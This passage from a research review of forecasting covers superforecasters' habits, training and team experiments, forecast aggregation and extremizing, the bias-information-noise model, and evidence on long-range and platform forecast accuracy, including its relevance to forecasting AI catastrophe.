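Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. Updating and deliberation time had a correlation of 0.54, and adding training and teamwork to all these raised the figure to 0.64. How people behaved during the tournament therefore predicted their accuracy better than the traits and knowledge they started with. Intelligence also predicted accuracy less well over time. Scores on Raven's, an intelligence test, had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. This fits the idea that practice narrows the gap between more and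 less intelligent forecasters, although the two sets of questions also differed.

### Small, frequent revisions

Tetlock has written that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating and self-improvement, is the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster, about three times as powerful as intelligence. Kokotajlo could not find data for this claim or an explanation of how Tetlock had measured perpetual beta. The nearest published figures are the correlations with accuracy of 0.49 for updating and 0.23 for fluid intelligence.

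Part of the 0.49 correlation between updating and accuracy comes from timing. Someone who forecasts again a week before a question closes has an easier task than she had at the start, and the later forecast improves her average. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the correlation disappeared.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, measured separately how often people revised their forecasts and how far they moved them. A forecaster who says 25%, then 45%, then 9% has made two revisions, of 20 and 36 percentage points, which average 28. The study covered 515 people who worked alone, over all four seasons. To avoid circular results, the researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

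People who made smaller revisions were more accurate (a correlation of 0.45), as were people who revised more often (0.32). Those who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.292 on the 0–2 scale, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 points at a time. Superforecasters, who worked in elite teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

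Making small revisions and updating often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts and higher fluid intelligence, but didn't log in more often or follow more news links. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their forecasts improved as a question went on. They also knew more about politics, scored higher on open-mindedness and followed more news.

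Accurate forecasters made small revisions mostly because they had less to correct, so their example does not show that forecasters should force themselves to do the same. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made them 0.3% better. Small revisions may also suit politics better than subjects where news comes in large jumps, such as drug trials.

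### Base rates and written reasons

Kokotajlo summarises the method Tetlock attributes to superforecasters. They break a question into parts that are easier to estimate, which Tetlock calls "Fermi-izing" after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They start from how often similar things have happened (the outside view), then adjust cautiously for the details of the case (the inside view). Finally, they seek out other people's views and combine them with their own. Much of this comes from interviews, and the project published no correlation for breaking questions into parts. Tetlock's earlier exercise on the break-up of Canada shows that splitting a question can also do harm.

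The evidence on base rates is better. In the project's training, volunteers learned to find a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and could tag each forecast with the principles they had used. Forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best tag. But people may not report their own reasoning accurately, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed forecasters' written explanations.

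The researchers trained a program on 200 explanations, half with a comparison class and half without, and used it to estimate the probability that any other explanation contained one. Words such as "last", "average" and "highest" were strong clues that it did. Other software scored the explanations for dialectical complexity (how far the writer weighs competing views) and elaborative complexity (how far the writer gives multiple reasons for one view).

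In the Good Judgment data, accuracy correlated at 0.32 with the use of comparison classes and at 0.28 with dialectical complexity. Accurate forecasters also wrote more about the past and less about the future. In the fourth season, the program's estimate of comparison-class use predicted accuracy better than the forecasters' own tags did (0.33 versus 0.15).

These figures mix several groups. Superforecasters wrote longer explanations, partly for their teammates, and longer explanations score higher on all these measures. A second sample consisted of 485 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who did not forecast in teams. They took part in a 2019 IARPA tournament. In this sample, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with comparison classes, 0.20 with dialectical complexity, 0.11 with elaborative complexity and 0.12 with length alone. The correlations for comparison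 classes and dialectical complexity were significantly stronger than the one for length, so the content of an explanation does give some information about its writer's accuracy, but not much.

### A worked forecast

One question in the 2019 tournament was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September. Karvetski and colleagues quote one forecaster who speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention and another who noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second remark is a starting point for estimating a base rate. The judgements in the following calculation are invented for illustration.

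The question covers 102 days. There was no such launch in the five periods of that length before 20 June 2019, but there was at least one in each of the four periods before those, back to the end of 2016. Zero out of five does not justify a forecast of 0%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1/7, or 14%, for the last five periods and 5/11, or 45%, for all nine.

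Which figure applies depends on whether North Korea returns to its 2017 behavior, so the forecaster weights each figure by the probability of its case. If she gives a return a 25% chance, her starting forecast is 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 14%, or about 22%.

On 30 June, Donald Trump met Kim at the border between the two Koreas. Suppose the forecaster thinks such a meeting is half as likely if a launch is coming as it is otherwise. She then applies Bayes' rule by halving her odds of a launch. Her odds were 22 to 78, or about 0.28, so they fall to about 0.14, which is a probability of 12%.

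On 25 July, North Korea fired two short-range missiles, which did not count as a qualifying launch. About a third of the period had by then passed without one, so the forecaster lowers her forecast from 12% to about 8%. If she thinks short-range tests are twice as likely when a longer-range launch is coming as when one is not, she doubles the odds, and the forecast rises to 15%.

No qualifying launch came before the deadline, so a forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 on the 0–1 scale. North Korea tested a medium-range missile designed for submarines on 2 October, two days too late to count. The example shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of comparison class.

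### Fine-grained probabilities

Intelligence agencies often avoid numerical probabilities because they reasonably doubt that 15% means anything different from 20%, though verbal estimates can be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable.

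Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether the detail in numerical forecasts carried information. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, divided the probability scale into equal bins, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If the event happens, this rounding improves the first forecast's score and worsens the second's. Rounding therefore makes the average score worse only if people had good reason to say 95% in some cases and 70% in others.

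The table shows the median increase in Brier score across questions. Two bins correspond roughly to calling something likely or unlikely, and three bins to low, medium and high confidence.

| Group | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

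Rounding forecasts to two or three bins made every group less accurate. With seven bins, the loss for untrained people was too small to distinguish from chance. The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were low. Their median score was 0.032 on the 0–1 scale, and 10% of that is about 0.003.

The average superforecaster's forecasts supported dividing the probability scale into about 11 bins, roughly 10 percentage points apart. Kokotajlo first wrote that rounding to the nearest 5 points reduced superforecasters' accuracy, and later corrected this to 10. The estimate of 11 bins also depends on the amount of data, because small losses of accuracy are easier to detect in people who answer many questions.

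Most of the benefit of precision came near the ends of the scale. When superforecasters gave a probability below about 14%, rounding to seven bins worsened their median score by 32%, compared with 1% for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many people were overconfident. The test doesn't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

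### What the correlations cannot show

Effort may make people more accurate, but doing well may also encourage them to put in more effort. The project's volunteers could see their scores and rankings, and those near the top had more reason to keep logging in. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* raises a similar problem with knowledge, since people who know more about politics may enjoy the tournament more, and people who become absorbed in it learn more about politics. The project avoided this problem for training and teamwork by assigning them at random, but researchers can't do that with intelligence or curiosity.

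Open-minded people tended to score slightly higher on the intelligence and knowledge tests. Once the researchers controlled for those scores, training and teamwork, open-mindedness was no longer a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. People in teams deliberated longer, so the correlation between deliberation time and accuracy partly reflects the benefits of working with others.

The volunteers, mostly well-educated American men, were also unusually willing to forecast foreign politics for months, and the main analysis included only those who continued for two seasons. Professionals whose jobs require forecasts might differ less in effort, in which case updating would be a weaker predictor of who was most accurate.

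### Finding good forecasters early

A forecaster's track record remains the best guide to future accuracy, and it need not be very long. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, when people had attempted about 15 on average. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart in accuracy over the next 174 questions.

Tests taken beforehand predict accuracy much less well than a season's results do. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% on a test battery that correlates 0.31 with accuracy would average about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. The top 2% by a season's results would be expected to average 1.6. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared traits measured before two seasons of another geopolitical tournament and likewise found that intelligence consistently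 predicted accuracy.

The way people update their forecasts can help identify accurate forecasters before any question has resolved. In the study by Atanasov and colleagues, the size of a person's revisions was about as stable across sets of questions as their accuracy, and it slightly improved predictions of that accuracy even when the researchers already knew the person's past scores. Researchers connected with FRI have continued to look for faster methods, and *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Pavel Atanasov, Ezra Karger and Tetlock, 2025) presents a scoring method intended to be one.

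Such shortcuts would be most valuable for questions that take decades to resolve, because nobody can build up a track record on them in time. But the evidence for these shortcuts comes from questions that mostly closed within months, and a test that identifies people who are good at those may not identify the best judges of distant events.

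## Experiments and statistical models: training, teams and combined forecasts

Personality tests and activity logs can help identify people who are likely to forecast well, but not what would make anyone forecast better. The Good Judgment Project tested whether training and teamwork would by randomly assigning volunteers to them. The groups differed only by chance at the start, so a large gap in accuracy afterwards should come from the training or the team.

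### Training and teams in the first two seasons

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues divided 1,593 volunteers among nine groups of about 177. A third had no training. Another third spent about 45 minutes on probability training, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. The rest learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and keep their probabilities consistent. Within each third, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 that shared news and arguments on a website.

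The table gives average Brier scores on the 0–2 scale for questions open for at least a month. It leaves out scenario training, whose results mostly fell between the other two.

| Working arrangement | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
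| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Among people working alone, probability training improved scores by 9% in the first week of a question and 6% in the last. Among untrained people, teamwork improved scores by 5% in the first week and 29% in the last, which would fit with teammates helping mainly by passing on news. These averages don't adjust for people answering different questions, but when the researchers compared people within each question, training and teamwork both still helped by much more than chance would explain. Medical Xpress (2015) reports an overall team advantage of about 10%.

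Team members also had a lesson in working together, which covered standards of evidence and constructive criticism. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the team from that of the lesson. People who could see other people's forecasts but not discuss them did better than forecasters who worked alone and worse than teams.

The second season repeated the experiment with probability training and teams of up to 15. Both helped again, though their benefits overlapped, and untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else. In the last week of a question, trained and untrained teams had the same score, 0.16. The comparison probably understates the effect of training, because some people in the untrained group had taken the scenario course the year before.

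Team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both seasons. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, an analysis of the teams' conversations, found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. However, nobody assigned people to comment or cooperate more, and keener forecasters may simply write more.

Better methods can still produce worse forecasts on a single question. A question in the first season asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse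 than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. These scores are equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%.

### Four seasons of training

*Developing expert political judgment* follows the training through all four seasons among people who worked alone. The course changed from year to year but never took more than an hour. By the third season it had ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six were about probability: use comparison classes, hunt for the right information, adjust forecasts when appropriate, use mathematical models, review past forecasts, and select the right questions to work on. The other four were about politics: know the powerful players, know the norms of institutions, consider other perspectives, and allow for wildcards.

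| Season | Untrained: score (people) | Trained: score (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 6 to 11%, which omits the second season's 12%. The gains equal 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the differences between forecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical trained forecaster was more accurate than 61 to 73% of untrained ones. That is a large gain for an hour of training, though much smaller than the gap between ordinary volunteers and superforecasters.

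Extra practice explains little of the gain from training. Trained people made no more forecasts in total than untrained people, and in the fourth season they reported spending about as much time on the tournament (3.7 hours a week, compared with 4.1 for untrained people). They did return to the same question more often, especially in the third season, when they made 4.27 forecasts per question and untrained people made 1.90. The researchers attributed about a fifth of the gain to this habit in the first and third seasons, and found no clear effect in the other two. Experience alone had no visible benefit. Untrained veterans scored the same as untrained newcomers in the second season and slightly worse in the third.

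Drop-out is a more serious concern. The analysis left out people who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, and in the first season this removed more trained than untrained people. If the weaker trained forecasters were the ones who gave up, the course would look better than it was. But Mellers and colleagues found a clear benefit in the same season, and their test statistics imply that they kept nearly everyone in the analysis. They also report that only 7% of participants dropped out in the first season and 3% in the second. The gain was largest in the second season, when the 30-question rule removed few people from either group.

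Newcomers provide another check because none of them had chosen to return from an earlier season. Training improved their scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth seasons. None of these gains is statistically significant alone, but all three are positive. Among returning forecasters, the gains were 13% in the second season and 9% in the third. Repeating the course may have helped them, or the people who benefited may have been more likely to return. The newcomers' results are therefore a more reliable estimate of the effect of taking the course once.

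No experiment tested the ten principles separately. Trained forecasters did tag their explanations with the principles, and tags for the probability principles as a group were associated with better accuracy, while tags for the political principles were not. Tags for reviewing past forecasts were associated with much worse scores, probably because people review the forecasts that went wrong.

### The dispute over question choice and timing

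Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when to answer them. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two seasons with item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the test. Once they controlled for forecasters' choice of questions and timing, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. They argue that some forecasters looked better than they were because they picked easy questions or waited until the answer was nearly clear.

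In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills that accurate forecasters need. She has proposed an experiment with the critics in which everyone answers every question in the same period.

The original study partly addressed the problem. It compared people within each question, and the benefits remained when the researchers controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. But such controls can also hide a real benefit. If a course teaches people to put their effort where it is most useful, an analysis that holds question choice constant will miss some of what they learned. The critics' version of the question is still the relevant one for surveys about AI risk, because respondents usually answer the same questions at about the same time, so skill at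 choosing questions and waiting for news can't help them.

### Combining forecasts step by step

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. Suppose three people say 55%, 65% and 80%, and the event happens. On the 0–1 scale, their scores average 0.122, while their average forecast of 66.7% scores 0.111. The difference, 0.011, is the variance of the three forecasts. The difference equals the variance whatever the outcome, so an average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

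Averaging forecasts improves accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each forecast has a random error of about 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of 25 forecasts has an error of about 2 points. But people who read the same newspapers make some of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 25 forecasts has an error of nearly 5 points, and adding more people will never bring it below about 4.5.

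The next step is to give more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, as the project's algorithm did. If the person who said 80% has the best record and made her forecast yesterday, the algorithm might count it twice, which would raise the combined forecast from 66.7% to 70%.

The last step is extremizing, which moves the combined forecast away from 50%. A common method converts the probability to odds, raises the odds to a power greater than 1 and converts the result back. For example, a forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Squaring the odds gives about 5.44, which converts back to a probability of 5.44/(1 + 5.44), or about 84%.

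### When extremizing helps and when it harms

The case for extremizing rests mainly on forecasters having different evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015) point out that a weighted average does not behave as if it pools forecasters' information. It always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, even when their combined evidence would justify more confidence than any one forecaster has.

Suppose an event has a base rate of 50% and two forecasters each know of a separate clue that multiplies the odds by 2.33. Each of them says 70%, and so does their average. Anyone who knew both clues would multiply the odds twice and say 84%. Extremizing the average by squaring its odds gives the same answer. But if both forecasters have the same clue, the right answer is still 70%, and squaring makes the forecast overconfident. According to the course notes *Better forecasting*, extremizing simulates the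 sharing of information, so there is nothing to simulate when everyone has the same information. In this example, extremizing wrongly and wrongly failing to extremize each worsen the Brier score by about 0.02 on average.

Random errors give another reason to extremize, as Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so someone who should say 95% has little room to err upwards and plenty to err downwards. If half of a group says 99% and the other half says 81%, their errors are about equal in log odds, but their average is 90%, below the 95% they should say. Taking the median of many forecasts avoids this problem.

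When an event is rare, moving the average forecast away from 50% can be a mistake. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving it away from the base rate instead. Suppose the base rate is 5% and two people with separate evidence both say 20%. Each person's evidence has multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone with both pieces would say 54%. Squaring the odds of 20% would lower the forecast to 6%, even though both pieces of evidence made the event more likely. The paper's own method made the average less extreme in 18 to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. It did so more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

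Extremizing also requires choosing the power. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* notes that extremizing has worked well on geopolitical questions, but that this choice adds a degree of freedom, which makes it easy to fit the past too closely. An expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke, because it should usually bring small gains and occasionally large losses. However, the amount of extremizing that worked best in the third season also improved the superforecasters' market prices in the fourth. This is decent evidence that extremizing works on similar questions in the same tournament, but weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

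Teamwork and extremizing partly substitute for each other, because when teammates have shared their evidence, their forecasts already reflect it. Kokotajlo reports that the project adjusted how much it extremized based on the diversity and sophistication of the forecasters. Its algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters little, and one superforecaster beat it in the second season.

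### Bias, information and noise

Training, teamwork and selection all improved accuracy, but the experiments don't show which kinds of error they reduced. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical model called BIN to estimate this. They explain its parts with a game in which people predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads.

Someone with no information should give two heads a 25% chance, and would score 0.1875 on average on the 0–1 scale. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which improves the average score to 0.125. A forecaster with the same information who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0% or 60%. Her forecasts are too high on average, a bias that worsens her score to 0.13. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss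 and mistakes it for the first one. He also says 0% or 50%, so his average forecast is a correct 25%, but his forecasts vary independently of the outcome. This noise worsens his score to 0.25.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity, Z*, that sums all the evidence for and against the event, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster has her own reading of the evidence, Z, which the model converts into a probability. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone omniscient. Noise is the variance of Z minus this covariance.

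An improvement in accuracy is hard to divide among its causes because they interact. Suppose a forecaster has no information about an event with even odds, and her forecasts are so noisy that she says 0% or 100% at random. Her average score is 0.5. Removing the noise first improves it to 0.25, and adding perfect information then brings it to 0. In the opposite order, adding the information has no effect because her answers are still random, and removing the noise then gains the whole 0.5. The researchers average each cause's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Here, removing noise accounts for 0.375 of the 0.5 improvement and adding information for 0.125.

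They applied the model to yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, using the forecasts people held 30 days before each question resolved. The percentages below come from their estimates, and some rows don't total 100 because of rounding.

| Comparison | Estimated fall in Brier score | Share from less noise | Share from less bias | Share from more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people alone | 7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
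| Training, for people in teams | 12% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 14% | 59% | 26% | 14% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 18% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 33% | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Superforecasters against untrained people alone | 47% | 50% | 32% | 17% |

Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias and expected superforecasters to stand out for picking up subtle clues. The estimates for noise are the most certain. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The model gives only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, so the 30% share in that row could easily be wrong.

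### What the split assumes

The split depends on the model's assumptions that the hidden quantities follow bell curves, that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the questions are independent with a common base rate. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that broke some of these assumptions, and it still recovered roughly the right values. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a simple game. When the researchers added noise, bias or information to what people saw, the model detected the change.

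Another assumption is that forecasters don't know about their own noise and bias. A person who knew her judgement was noisy would move her forecasts towards the base rate to compensate. The model could not distinguish her from someone with less noise and less information.

The definition of noise matters even more. The model counts overconfidence as noise, because random error tends to make forecasts too extreme, and "bias" refers only to probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Many psychologists would call overconfidence a bias. The course warned people about overconfidence, and Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters were less overconfident, so part of the 89% in the top row comes from classifying overconfidence as noise. The noise term may also include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe.

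These results concern individuals. Among crowds, superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters came entirely from discrimination, which is consistent with the individual results if averaging had removed most of the noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Training that mostly reduces noise should therefore improve a large group's average forecast less than one person's forecast.

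The model also showed that, about ten days before a question closed, superforecasters' average forecasts of change fell below the base rate and became more biased than those of ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly when the event doesn't happen, and a competitor might risk a rare heavy penalty for a better chance at first place. If this guess is right, it is a reason for caution about very low probabilities from people who learned to forecast in contests.

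### Groups that never learn the answer

Everyone in these experiments saw their scores when questions resolved. A group debating whether AI will cause a catastrophe decades from now gets no such feedback. Training would probably still help such a group somewhat, because in *Developing expert political judgment* trained forecasters were more accurate from the start of the first season, before they could have learned much from their results.

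Teamwork looks less promising. Across the two seasons, teams' advantage over people working alone grew from 5 to 17% in the first week of a question to 29 to 38% in the last week. A debate about a distant event resembles the first week because there is little decisive news to share. Team members can still exchange evidence that others haven't seen, and the lecture slides *Aggregating Forecasts* advise organising teams to share information rather than just conclusions.

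Averaging needs no feedback either, and a group can use it on any question. A group can weight people by their records only if they have forecast other questions that resolved, and those questions may require different skills. Extremizing is hard to justify for people who have spent months reading the same arguments. On AI catastrophe they also lack an agreed base rate, so they wouldn't know whether extremizing should raise or lower their combined forecast.

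Discussion may bring a group's forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. Satopää and colleagues warn that efforts to reduce noise could lead forecasters to interpret evidence too uniformly, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. In the tournament, most groups overestimated the chance of change, which the researchers could detect because they knew change had occurred only about 19% of the time. Without outcomes, nobody can tell how much of a group's disagreement is information and how much is noise, or detect a bias that all its members share.

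## Evidence on long horizons and rare events

The questions in the 2011–2015 tournament mostly closed within months and left out events that looked nearly impossible. Skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe that could be decades away and that many people think very unlikely. Following the news and revising forecasts helps little if the decisive news won't come for years, and small mistakes about the present can grow into large ones over a long period. Forecasts of very low probabilities are also hard to check, because it takes a very large number of outcomes to show whether 0.1% or 1% was the better forecast.

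Researchers have scored very few forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search through past exercises that yielded little, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people).

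### How accuracy falls with time

Within a tournament, forecasts improve as the deadline approaches. In *Compromising improves forecasting*, individual accuracy rose gradually over about the last 100 days of a question, apart from a small dip around day 55. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters also did better in a question's last week than in its first. Accuracy improves because forecasters have more information and there is less time for surprises. These gains don't show how fast accuracy falls beyond a year.

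The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* made forecasts one to five years ahead, and they did worse the further they looked. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, is among those who go further and argue that long-range political forecasting is impossible, because tiny differences in today's conditions can lead to very different futures.

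### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock's early research also included a small side exercise with questions about 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions covered subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The last of them came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

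One set of questions asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one test explosion. Thirteen people answered for 21 countries in 1988, and 34 answered for 21 countries in 1997. The other set, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. The researchers classified respondents as experts based on the respondents' own descriptions of their careers and publications. There were 4 nuclear experts in 1988, 11 nuclear experts in 1997, and 9 border experts.

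The table gives Brier scores on the 0–1 scale, averaged over the three horizons. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The discrimination figures come from a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024).

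| Subject | Group | Brier score | Discrimination at 5 years | Discrimination at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.097 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| Borders | Non-experts | 0.092 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Experts and non-experts both did much better than chance on nuclear weapons and borders, even 25 years ahead. Someone who knew only how often the events happened overall would have scored about 0.08 on the nuclear questions and 0.13 on the border questions. Experts did better than non-experts on nuclear weapons, and their advantage in discrimination grew with time. On borders, experts did no better, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as they did on nuclear weapons.

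The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where the nuclear experts gained.

| Country | Declared and tested by the deadline? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |

The experts gave higher probabilities to all three countries that went on to test weapons, and lower ones to most of the others. But three countries is a small sample, and one of them, India, had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so the question was whether it would openly arm itself. The researchers compared the groups across 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Pakistan's 1998 tests settled five of these combinations, and only ten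 of the 126 had the answer yes.

According to the commentary, a government that acted whenever the experts' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases, with false alarms in 4% of the rest. The 82% figure has the same problem, because only Pakistan in the 1997 survey met the criteria within five years. It seems to mean that 9 of the 11 experts gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

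Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and little time to think. They also tested how the result would have changed if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war in the same period would have eliminated it. A single unlikely event could therefore have reversed the verdict on who had better judgement, which is a reason for caution when judging forecasts of catastrophe.

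The commentary endorses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for the difference between the two subjects. Expertise should help most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs certain technology and political motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for too many local reasons for anyone to be an expert on all of them.

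It is hard to say which of these subjects AI catastrophe resembles. Some influences on AI progress are fairly regular, and Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value. But these trends mainly help predict when powerful AI will arrive, and there are no past cases to show how often such systems cause disasters. The 25-year study also compared specialists with other well-informed people, not with superforecasters, so it can't show which group to believe about AI. It does refute the strongest claim, that nobody can forecast any political event decades ahead.

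### One million forecasts on four platforms

In October 2026, *PNAS* published a much larger study, in which a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

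The main result was good calibration. According to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, across platforms and in many of the subjects. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, also reports that calibration emerges early, while information is still scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il, it was already visible a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate after that mostly through better discrimination between events that happened and events that didn't.

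Longer horizons therefore seem to reduce discrimination more than calibration. The 25-year study found a similar pattern. Averaged over all three horizons, calibration error was only 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, and nearly all the difference between the nuclear experts and non-experts came from how well they separated the countries. But a crowd can stay calibrated by falling back on the base rate, which it can't do for a new kind of event because no base rate exists. A quarter of a contract's length may also be only a few days, and because the data cover ten years, they can't include any question that took longer to resolve.

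The good overall result also hides errors in particular subjects. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. Opposite errors can cancel out when subjects are combined. If events given a 70% chance happened 65% of the time in one subject and 75% in another, an equal mix of the two would look perfectly calibrated.

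Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found similar unevenness in 292 million trades on 327,000 yes-or-no contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the time remaining, the subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades together accounted for 87.3% of the variation in calibration. A price of 70 cents can therefore correspond to somewhat different probabilities in different markets.

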